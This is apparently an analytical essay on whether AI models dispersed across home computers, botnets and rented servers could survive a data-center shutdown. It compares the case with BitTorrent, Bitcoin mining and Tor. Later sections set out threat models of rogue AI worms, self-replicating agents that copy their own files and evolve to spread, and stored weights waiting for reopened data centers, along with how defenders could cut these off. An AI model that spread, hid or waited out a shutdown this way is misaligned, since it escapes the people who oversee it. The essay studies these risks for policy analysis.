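BitTorrent, released in July 2001, splits a file into pieces that people download from one another. Each downloader also uploads, so a file gains sources as more people download it. At first, people found one another through trackers, servers that list who has which file. Courts could shut these down, but *One Bad Apple Spoils the Bunch* (2011) describes two alternatives. Computers that are already connected can exchange lists of other members, and they can use a distributed hash table, a directory divided among the members' computers.

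The main BitTorrent table works like this:

1. The software calculates a 160-bit number, called the infohash, from a description of the file. A magnet link on a website contains this number.
2. Each computer in the table has its own 160-bit number, usually random. It keeps address lists for files whose infohashes are close to its own number.
3. Someone who wants the file asks the closest computers they know of for others that are closer still, and repeats this until no closer ones turn up.
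4. The last computers reached return the internet addresses of people who have the file. The newcomer downloads from those people and joins the list.

"Close" here has nothing to do with geography. The distance between two numbers *a* and *b* is:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *a* XOR *b*

XOR compares the numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. With four-bit numbers, the distance from file 1011 to computer 1001 is 0010, or 2, and the distance to computer 0011 is 1000, or 8. Computer 1001 is closer, so it would keep the file's address list.

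Each computer stores the addresses of many others with numbers near its own and a few far away, so each step of a search can roughly halve the remaining distance. *Efficient Indexing of the BitTorrent Distributed Hash Table* (2010) explains that the number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. A search among 16 million computers, about the low end of the number online at any moment in 2013, takes at most about 24 steps, and doubling the network adds one more.

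Some central parts remain. A new member needs the address of at least one existing member, which the software usually gets from a few well-known servers. People also still need a website or search program to find a film's infohash, because the table can't look up a film by its title.

The table doesn't hide users' addresses either. *I Know Where You are and What You are Sharing* (2011) used it every hour to collect the addresses of people sharing the 50,000 most popular files. Copyright owners can do the same, then send warnings or sue. BitTorrent has survived even though its users are easy to find.

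### The Pirate Bay

The Pirate Bay, founded in Sweden in 2003, became the best-known website for finding BitTorrent files. Swedish police seized its servers in May 2006, but the site was back within three days, partly on servers in the Netherlands. A Swedish court sentenced its founders to prison in 2009. After a second seizure in December 2014, the site stayed offline for more than seven weeks, but other sites put up copies of its index. The monitoring company Excipio found that the number of addresses sharing files by BitTorrent fell by only a few percent after the 2014 seizure and recovered within days.

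The Pirate Bay's index became small enough to copy easily after the site switched to magnet links in 2012. One user fit about 1.6 million of the links into a 90 MB file. A central website is less of a weakness if anyone can keep a copy of its contents.

### Why file sharing declined

*Understanding BitTorrent Through Real Measurements* (2011) reports that BitTorrent had more than 100 million users and made up about 22% of daily traffic on North American home connections. By late 2015, the network-equipment company Sandvine put that share at about 5%. Part of the drop came from video streaming, which made total traffic much larger, so the amount of file sharing fell less than its share did.

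Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang (2014) studied a Swedish law of April 2009 that made it easier to identify people who shared files. In the law's first six months, internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36%. The effect then faded, possibly because few people ended up in court.

Brett Danaher and colleagues (2020) found that when Britain blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, people moved to other pirate sites and did not use legal services more. Blocking 53 sites in 2014 reduced piracy and raised the use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12% among the people affected. Broad enforcement seems to work better than action against a single famous site, at least when a legal alternative exists.

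The supply of legal alternatives also affects piracy, even when the law does not change. In December 2007 the American broadcaster NBC withdrew its programs from Apple's iTunes store. Danaher and colleagues (2010) found that piracy of those programs rose by about 11% compared with other networks' programs. The law had not changed, so the increase probably came from people who had been willing to pay. These studies suggest that law and better services both reduced piracy, and that a law's effect fades unless the authorities keep enforcing it.

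Governments that closed the data centers would remove the legal service that competes with running AI at home. The NBC case suggests that more people would then want to run open-weight models themselves.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

File sharing uses little power. Bitcoin mining is closer to AI in its power use because it runs specialized chips day and night. Miners' machines make enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and whoever finds an answer adds the next block of payments to Bitcoin's shared ledger and earns new bitcoins. The network's total computing power, or hash rate, is measured in guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10¹⁸ guesses per second.

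China had about half the world's hash rate before it banned mining in mid-2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. Its share had already been falling for a year, as The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* reports. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives these figures for the whole network:

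| Date | Hash rate (EH/s) |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2021 | 57 |
| 21 December 2021 | 194, almost the level before the ban |
| February 2022 | 248, a record |

The low point exaggerates the loss because analysts estimate the hash rate from the number of blocks miners find, which varies by chance from day to day. Averaged over a week, the fall was closer to half. Recovery took about six months by either measure.

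Bitcoin's rules helped. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that miners find a block every ten minutes on average. A miner with hash rate *h* in a network with a total of *H* then earns, on average:

daily income = (*h* / *H*) × total daily reward

If half of Bitcoin's miners leave, the income of those who remain doubles once the network adjusts the mining difficulty. China's ban therefore made it more profitable for miners elsewhere to add machines, and many Chinese miners shipped theirs abroad. The American share of the hash rate rose from about 11% in January 2021 to 38% a year later.

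Mining also continued inside China. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of mining was zero in July and August 2021 and 22% in September. Miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, so the centre thinks many had kept going and used foreign proxy services to disguise their location. Others used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. China's share was 21% in January 2022.

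Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global mining at 14.1% in late 2025, when miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data center boom in some provinces, according to a Reuters report reprinted by GulfBase (2025). *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives the latest estimate as 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s. In absolute terms, that is nearly three times the Cambridge figure for January 2022, though newer chips are faster and the two organizations may count differently. Five years after the ban, China has lost most of its share of mining but still ranks third in the world.

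Miners have found it harder to get around a loss of electricity than a ban. Philpot reports that Iran's hash rate fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes on its energy infrastructure in February 2026, and that it had not recovered by the third quarter. In Kazakhstan, where many Chinese miners had moved, power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop temporarily in the winter of 2021–22.

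Money matters even more for the network as a whole. Bitcoin's global hash rate is about 12% below its December 2025 peak, mainly because bitcoin's price has roughly halved since October 2025 and older machines cost more to run than they earn. Some mining companies are converting their sites to AI.

### Tor under national blocking

Tor, the anonymity network that the Sefnit botnet misused, sends each user's traffic through three volunteer-run computers called relays. The project publishes a list of most relays, so a government can block every address on it, as China began to do in 2009. Tor's developers responded with bridges, which are relays that are not on the public list. Users learn about bridges a few at a time.

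Russia began blocking Tor in December 2021, when Tor had more than 300,000 daily users there. Direct connections fell and the use of bridges grew. Blocking makes Tor slower and harder to use, which probably drives away occasional users, but it doesn't affect users in other countries.

Tor is only partly decentralized, because it relies on fewer than a dozen trusted servers to agree on the list of relays every hour. These servers have kept working because they are in countries where Tor is legal, mainly in Europe and North America.

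### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the full set of weights, about 220 GB, on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies and links, but it could not delete the files on people's computers.

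Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest model on a MacBook at 4 bits per weight. Meta openly released a better model, Llama 2, that July. After that, few people had reason to want the leaked version, and Meta had little reason to pursue it. The leak therefore shows how fast weights can spread, but it is weak evidence of how well they would survive years of determined suppression.

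Developers publish most open-weight models deliberately. Many, including much of the Qwen family, have come with the Apache 2.0 license, which a developer cannot revoke for people who follow its terms. A government could still ban a model, and Hugging Face could remove it. That would stop casual downloads but leave existing copies in place.

Those copies could spread quickly. Uploading a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model over a 20-megabit-per-second home connection takes an hour and a half. If everyone who had a copy sent it to one new person in that time, and kept doing so, a single copy would become a million in 30 hours.

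If someone leaked a model too large to run at home, hobbyists could still store it for years and wait for hardware that could run it. An ordinary hard drive can hold a 4-bit copy of a five-trillion-parameter model.

Record companies also flooded Kazaa with fake files, and Jian Liang and colleagues (2005) found that more than half the copies of many popular songs were corrupted or decoys. BitTorrent checks every piece of a file against its hash, so nobody can alter a download unnoticed, but anyone can publish a different file under a convincing name. A tampered model would be harder to notice than a fake song because it may seem normal until it does something harmful, so people would need to get the correct hash from a source they trust.

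### What helped networks survive

Only Napster stopped everywhere at once, because it relied on an index that one company controlled. Gnutella had no such index but still shrank after an injunction against LimeWire, while The Pirate Bay survived with a central website that others could copy. Being able to replace a lost part seems to matter more than having no central part.

Users also need a reason to contribute. Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman (2000) found that almost 70% of Gnutella users shared no files and that the top 1% of sharers provided nearly half of all responses. The network therefore depended on a small group, and American record companies later sued thousands of individual sharers. BitTorrent encourages uploading by giving faster downloads to people who upload, and Bitcoin pays its miners.

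Most of these networks could move to countries with more permissive laws. The Pirate Bay moved servers to the Netherlands, and Chinese Bitcoin miners moved to Kazakhstan and the United States. None of these networks has faced an enforced worldwide ban, which would be much harder to withstand.

Finally, most users could wait. A film can download overnight, and a Bitcoin payment normally takes ten minutes or more to enter the ledger. Tor's users accept slow pages in return for privacy. These are a few famous cases, and networks that failed early with few users are easy to overlook, so these conditions are a reasonable guide but an untested one.

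### Sharing a model and running one

BitTorrent is a good comparison for storing and copying weights, but a weaker one for running a model split across many computers, because every part must be online at once. If 15 people each have a complete copy of a file and are online half the time, independently of one another, at least one copy is available 99.997% of the time, and each additional person with a copy raises that figure. If they instead each hold one part of a split model, with no spares, the whole model is available only 0.003% of the time. Splitting it into more parts makes it even less available unless other people keep spare copies of them.

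| Use | What a member contributes | What must be online | Acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on BitTorrent | Disk space and uploads | Every piece, from any mix of members | Hours or days |
| Bitcoin mining | Specialized chips and a lot of power | Any miners | Minutes |
| Tor | A connection and uploads | Three relays per user | About a second |
| Complete model at home | One computer with enough memory | That computer | Seconds to minutes |
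| Model split among homes | Graphics cards and power | One machine for each part | A fraction of a second per hop |

Lending hardware to an AI network also costs more than sharing files. Sharing files from a small computer that draws an extra 5 watts costs an American household well under a dollar a month, while lending a 350-watt graphics card around the clock costs more than $40. Bitcoin miners accept much larger bills, but they get paid. An AI network could pay contributors too, but it would need a payment system that authorities could not easily cut off and customers willing to pay for slow answers.

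A person who runs a complete model at home avoids nearly all of these problems. They need the network only once, to download the file, and can then use the model without anyone else's cooperation. The history of file sharing suggests that a ban would reduce the number of people running models this way, perhaps by a lot, but would not get rid of the models.

This history is less relevant to an AI worm. People wanted music and films, so they kept Gnutella and BitTorrent going by reinstalling blocked software, finding new websites and moving servers abroad. The owners of hijacked devices have no such reason to help and would usually want the worm gone. Peer-to-peer botnets are a better comparison, and police and security companies have taken down several. A rogue AI would be more like BitTorrent if many people found it useful and chose to keep it running.

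## Whether dispersed AI keeps the abilities that would make it dangerous

Court orders against file sharing left millions of copied files in circulation, and a ban on open-weight models would probably leave millions of copies of those too. Many of the surviving models would be harmless. An eight-billion-parameter model on a phone can answer questions and draft letters, which no government would close data centers to prevent. It is less clear how many dangerous abilities AI would keep if it ran on scattered machines instead of in data centers.

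The argument that they would keep little has four steps:

1. AI is most dangerous when it has frontier ability, works faster than people and runs as a very large number of copies.
2. Dispersed hardware runs older or smaller models, writes slowly and has room for few copies.
3. The governments and companies working against it would keep their data centers, and with them the frontier models.
4. So dispersed AI would lose any serious contest.

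This fits a botnet of television boxes well. It fits gaming computers less well, and some harms take neither frontier ability nor large numbers.

### The number of copies

In his 2022 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimated how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. Drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the model would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the developer then spent the same amount of computing on running the finished model, it would get:

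10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

Training on that scale would take about 2,000 times as many operations as Grok 4 did, but today's chips could already run a population of that size. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten copies on Karnofsky's assumption. The world's 44 million H100-equivalents could therefore run about 440 million copies, and Amazon's New Carlisle site could run seven million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly expects that by about 2027 the computing used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

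A botnet of two million television boxes could run about 133,000 copies of a 26-billion-parameter model. That is less than 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure, and the model would be far less capable than the AI he had in mind. 华尔街见闻 equates this botnet with 40 H100s, which would be enough for only 400 human-level copies, and the boxes probably couldn't run even that many. A model with five trillion parameters needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to write ten tokens a second, if it uses all its parameters, and one copy would fill the memory of more than 600 boxes.

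Gaming computers could run a more useful model than the one on the boxes. If as many people lent a 24 GB card as ran Folding@home on their graphics cards at its peak, those cards could run at least 280,000 copies of Qwen3.8-27B.

Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the number of AIs because the AIs he imagines have only human-level skills and win by outnumbering people. But a single agent doesn't need other copies to empty a company's bank account.

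### The speed of work

At 0.39 tokens a second, a group of 15 television boxes writes about 33,700 tokens a day, or 25,000 words. Few people write that much in a week. But an agent spends most of its words on reasoning and on commands to other software, and a large project can easily take a million tokens:

1,000,000 tokens ÷ 0.39 tokens per second ≈ 2.6 million seconds, or 30 days

Reading files and web pages would take extra time. Other hardware is much faster. Saxton got about 13 tokens a second from a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap single-board computer, though the same model tried to switch on a nonexistent garage light.

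| Hardware and model | Tokens per second, one conversation | Words per day | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 television boxes, 26 billion parameters | 0.39 | 25,000 | 30 days |
| Single-board computer, 1 billion | 13 | 840,000 | 21 hours |
| Gaming card, 31 billion | 30 | 1.9 million | 9 hours |
| H100 with 128 conversations, 8 billion | 80 | 5.2 million | 3.5 hours |

So slow output is a much bigger problem for weak devices that share a model than for a good gaming computer that holds the whole model.

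More copies can make up for slow ones only where they can work side by side. Suppose a job takes *W* tokens, a share *s* of them has to come in sequence, and *N* copies write *v* tokens a second each. By a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the job takes:

time = (*W* / *v*) × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

Suppose a job requires 100 million tokens, and 1% of them have to be generated one after another. The botnet's 133,000 copies would finish the other 99% in about half an hour, but the million sequential tokens would still take 30 days. One H100 running 128 conversations at once would finish the whole job in about six hours, although with a smaller model.

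A television botnet would be much better at fraud than at research, because writing a million fraudulent messages involves almost no steps that depend on earlier ones, while designing a weapon or planning a long break-in involves many.

### Absolute and relative danger

Whether an older model can do harm depends on what the harm requires. Some harms take a fixed level of skill, and a model that reaches that level is an absolute danger, meaning it is dangerous no matter how good the best models are. Other harms require an attacker to keep up with defenders who are also improving, so the danger is relative.

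Let *H*(*t*) be the ability of the best model on home hardware at time *t*, and *D*(*t*) the ability of the models that defenders use. If a harm takes a fixed level of ability *K*, it becomes possible when:

*H*(*t*) ≥ *K*

The capability lag only delays that moment. In a contest, the attacker often has the easier job, because one overlooked weakness may be enough. If that advantage is worth *a* points of ability, the attacker can succeed when:

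*H*(*t*) ≥ *D*(*t*) − *a*

When the defenders use frontier models, home models can cause the harm only if the gap between the two is no larger than *a*, however much home models improve. The gap was about 12 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in February 2026, but nobody has measured *a*, which surely differs between kinds of attack.

The distinction builds on work on training costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. An *access effect* lets more groups train a model to a given level, which spreads absolute danger. A *performance effect* lets the groups with the most computing train better models than before. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, concludes that falling costs also help large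 investors in computing keep their lead.

A research brief from MIT (2026) argues that each extra dollar spent on training buys less improvement, so models trained with modest resources will eventually approach the best ones. If that is right, home hardware will be able to run models nearly as dangerous as the best. The scores so far don't clearly show the gap shrinking. The best frontier models gained at least seven points between May and October 2026, and it is unclear whether home models kept up.

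Most harms depend partly on a fixed level of skill and partly on how the attacker's AI compares with the defender's. Small models can already write convincing scam messages, though better filters can stop some of them. A government's better model doesn't make a known disease agent harder to produce, but it might help the government detect an outbreak sooner or develop a vaccine. Hiding from an investigation that uses frontier AI depends mostly on how the two sides' AI compares.

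The skill needed to break into a target depends on who maintains it. An off-brand television box gets no updates, so breaking in takes the same skill over time, or less as people publish its flaws. A browser or a phone from a large company gets harder to attack with each security fix its owner installs.

A weaker model can also try again. At the success rates that Air and colleagues measured against fixed targets, Qwen3.6-27B would need about three attempts on average to succeed, and Claude Opus 4.6 would need 1.2. That difference hardly matters if a failed attempt has no consequences, but it matters a lot if the first failure alerts a defender.

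### Cheap models in real attacks

Criminals are already using open models against weak targets. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen this rise since September. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorized access to commercial models. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

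This is good evidence of absolute danger, since the attackers did not need the best models to get past poor defenses. It is weaker evidence about dispersed hardware, because the NCSC mentions open models and resold commercial access together without saying how much each contributed, and many of the open models probably ran on rented servers.

Defenders can raise the skill that attackers need by fixing flaws in software. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who blamed the coming rise on flaws that people had "tolerated for far too long". Horne also said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These fixes don't protect devices that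 do not receive them, including many home routers and television boxes.

The NCSC's findings support the expert who told Live Science that human attackers were the more immediate worry. They also suggest that much ordinary cybercrime would continue under a ban on data centers, because a gaming computer can run the kind of model useful for such crime.

### When today's frontier reaches home machines

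Frontier models can do much more than this. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models solved the hardest hacking test UK AISI had built, although the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. On 1 December the NCSC responded with a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which advised all organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

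Home machines will probably reach that level too if progress continues, but forecasts differ on when. Adding Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months to December 2026 gives a date between June and December 2027. In July 2026 the blogger solresol estimated longer lags behind the frontier, of 14 to 28 months for gaming computers and 26 to 40 months for office desktops. Most of the delay for gaming computers comes after the first open models with the ability are released, because those models are usually too large for one graphics card.

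A rough calculation agrees with solresol's forecast that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos will run on a consumer graphics card in 2028 or 2029. Barry estimates that open models of any size lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so one might solve a test like UK AISI's by mid-2027. If that ability took another 10 to 20 months to fit on a consumer card, as solresol assumes, home machines would have it between April 2028 and March 2029.

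Solresol admits to a poor forecasting record and gives little evidence for some of these lags. Epoch AI bases its estimate on data, but the data are from 2025 and come from general tests, and small models may be further behind on long break-ins than on exam questions. A date between mid-2027 and early 2029 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

That date is a deadline for a fixed target. Solresol predicts that 2028 will be a very bad year for connected devices and home network equipment made before 2026, and that internet providers will have to upgrade their customers' routers. If the data centers closed first, small models would improve more slowly and the deadline could come years later.

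### Whether defenders keep the data centers

The relative danger of dispersed AI depends on which models the defenders have. If a government closes commercial data centers but keeps some for its own security agencies, it can run many copies of frontier models to search for dispersed AI.

If every data center closed, defenders would lose the same models as everyone else. Both sides would depend on home computers and private clusters, so the capability lag would give neither an advantage. Defenders would still have more people, more money and legal access to better hardware, but the claim that dispersed AI would lose any serious contest would rest on those advantages rather than on better AI. A government planning such a closure therefore has a strong reason to exempt a few well-guarded sites.

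Keeping frontier models also assumes that they will help the defenders. In Karnofsky's scenario, even the AIs that people try to use for help work against them. In that case, a model is most dangerous in the government's own data center, and using it to hunt for weaker copies could make matters worse. This objection is weaker if an ordinary criminal released the worm and nothing suggests that the frontier models would help it.

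### Borrowing ability from better hardware

Dispersed AI systems could supplement their weak hardware with rented servers, much as criminals already combine hijacked devices with rented servers.

A few machines with good graphics cards can direct many weaker ones, as they did in the University of Toronto worm test. A 350-watt gaming card that handles several requests at once can generate about 110 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model, or 9.5 million a day. A group of 15 television boxes generates 33,700 tokens a day, so one gaming card generates as many tokens as about 280 groups, or more than 4,000 boxes.

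This arrangement makes a worm faster and more capable, but it also means that cleaning one gaming computer, which Microsoft can usually reach, hurts the worm as much as cleaning 4,000 boxes. The weak devices would keep the worm's software and could resume work if the worm captured another good graphics card, so defenders would also have to prevent that.

Rented or stolen cloud access offers far more computing power than dispersed hardware. An AI with copies of its own weights could run on data-center chips, and Karnofsky notes that customers generally don't have to appear in person to rent server time. The AI would then depend on the cloud company, a way to pay and nobody checking who the customer was. Governments could make those checks stricter, and the company could close the account.

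Attackers can also use a commercial model without having its weights. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations using Claude that the company found and disrupted over six months. Suspected state-backed groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals were behind them. The cases show that a developer can cut off attackers' access to its model, at least when it notices the misuse, but not how many operations Anthropic missed.

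### Agents that spread as text files

The 2026 essay *Personality self-replicators* describes a way for AI agents to spread that needs very little hardware. An agent such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, consists of public software plus a few text files with its instructions, personality and memories. A language model, usually running on a commercial developer's servers, reads those files and decides what to do next. To copy itself, the agent only has to put its files on another computer, install the software and start it.

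The agent's files take up about 50 KB, so a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second can send them in a fiftieth of a second. Sending the weights of Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits would take six hours. The copied agent is as capable as the commercial model it relies on, so in principle even a cheap device could host an agent with frontier ability.

The essay also warns that agents would tend to evolve to spread better, whether or not anyone intended it, because they can edit their own files and the versions that spread best leave the most copies. The likely harms are scams, spam and wasted computing. The essay compares the threat to that of ordinary computer viruses and rates it well below that of a model that copies its own weights.

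These agents give up most of the independence that dispersal was supposed to provide. The essay identifies four ways to stop them:

- Hosting companies can shut down the servers they run on.
- Model developers can refuse their requests.
- Payment companies can cut off their money.
- Defenders can use flaws in the agent software.

An agent could move to another host or another developer's model, and payments in cryptocurrency are harder to block. But closing the data centers would stop every agent of this kind that relied on a commercial model, because its model could no longer run, even though its text files would survive.

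In a comment on the essay, its author expects these agents to move gradually to open models that they run themselves. A developer could then no longer cut them off. But they would need hardware that can hold the model, and they would have to copy perhaps 13.5 GB instead of 50 KB. An agent that switched from a frontier model to a home-sized one would become less capable and spread more slowly.

These mixed systems all regain ability by using better hardware or someone else's model, which gives whoever controls that hardware or model the power to cut them off. It is less certain that anyone would use that power in time, since a hosting company has little reason to look for an agent that pays its bills and causes no trouble.

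### Surviving until better hardware returns

A dispersed AI that did little harm during a shutdown might still be dangerous if it lasted until the shutdown ended. Karnofsky describes a world where people restrict human-level AI to a small share of the available computing, and he quotes Carl Shulman's description of the result as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that got into a few servers could multiply quickly because the hardware already existed. Reopened data centers would offer the same opportunity to an AI that had survived on household devices.

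The best reason to take this seriously is that storing a model is much easier than running it. A model small enough to run on a home computer could keep a much stronger one on an ordinary hard drive without being able to run it, and would need only enough skill to start it on a server later. The wait might be short, because closing data centers would be expensive and many people would press to reopen them. If the closure had stopped frontier training everywhere, the stored model would not fall behind newer ones.

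Botnets such as Emotet have come back in a similar way, but people rebuilt them. Nobody has yet seen an AI do this by itself. The longest of the 2026 tests lasted only a week.

Waiting is also risky for a system that makes mistakes. If a running copy has a chance *m* each day of doing something that leads to its removal, its chance of lasting *n* days is:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

| Daily chance of a fatal mistake | Chance of lasting six months | Chance of lasting three years |
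|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 33% |
| 1% | 16% | about 1 in 60,000 |

If each copy had a 1% chance of being lost each day, and copies failed independently, it would take about 42,000 copies to have an even chance that at least one lasted three years. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a method that finds one may find most of them. A worm can replace lost copies by continuing to spread, though each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice it. If it stops spreading, it still loses hosts as people throw out old devices.

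The AI would also need to have the goal of returning, or follow instructions from someone who wanted it to return. According to a 2025 study mentioned by Live Science, an agent's goals, persistence and access to tools contribute far more to the danger than its ability to copy itself. Small models have trouble finishing tasks that take an afternoon, and a plan that takes years would be much harder for them.

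Governments could also prepare for the return. They would decide when the data centers reopened, and they could require operators to wipe their machines, check customers' identities and report unusually large jobs. These rules would work much better if most countries adopted them, because an AI or its human allies could look for a country without them.

A weight file on a disconnected drive avoids nearly all the risks of waiting because it makes no mistakes and sends no traffic. It can also outlast the devices of a botnet if someone copies it to a new drive every few years. But a file that isn't running can't detect that the data centers have reopened, so a person has to keep it and load it again. A dangerous model seems more likely to come back this way than as a small AI that hides in television boxes for years.
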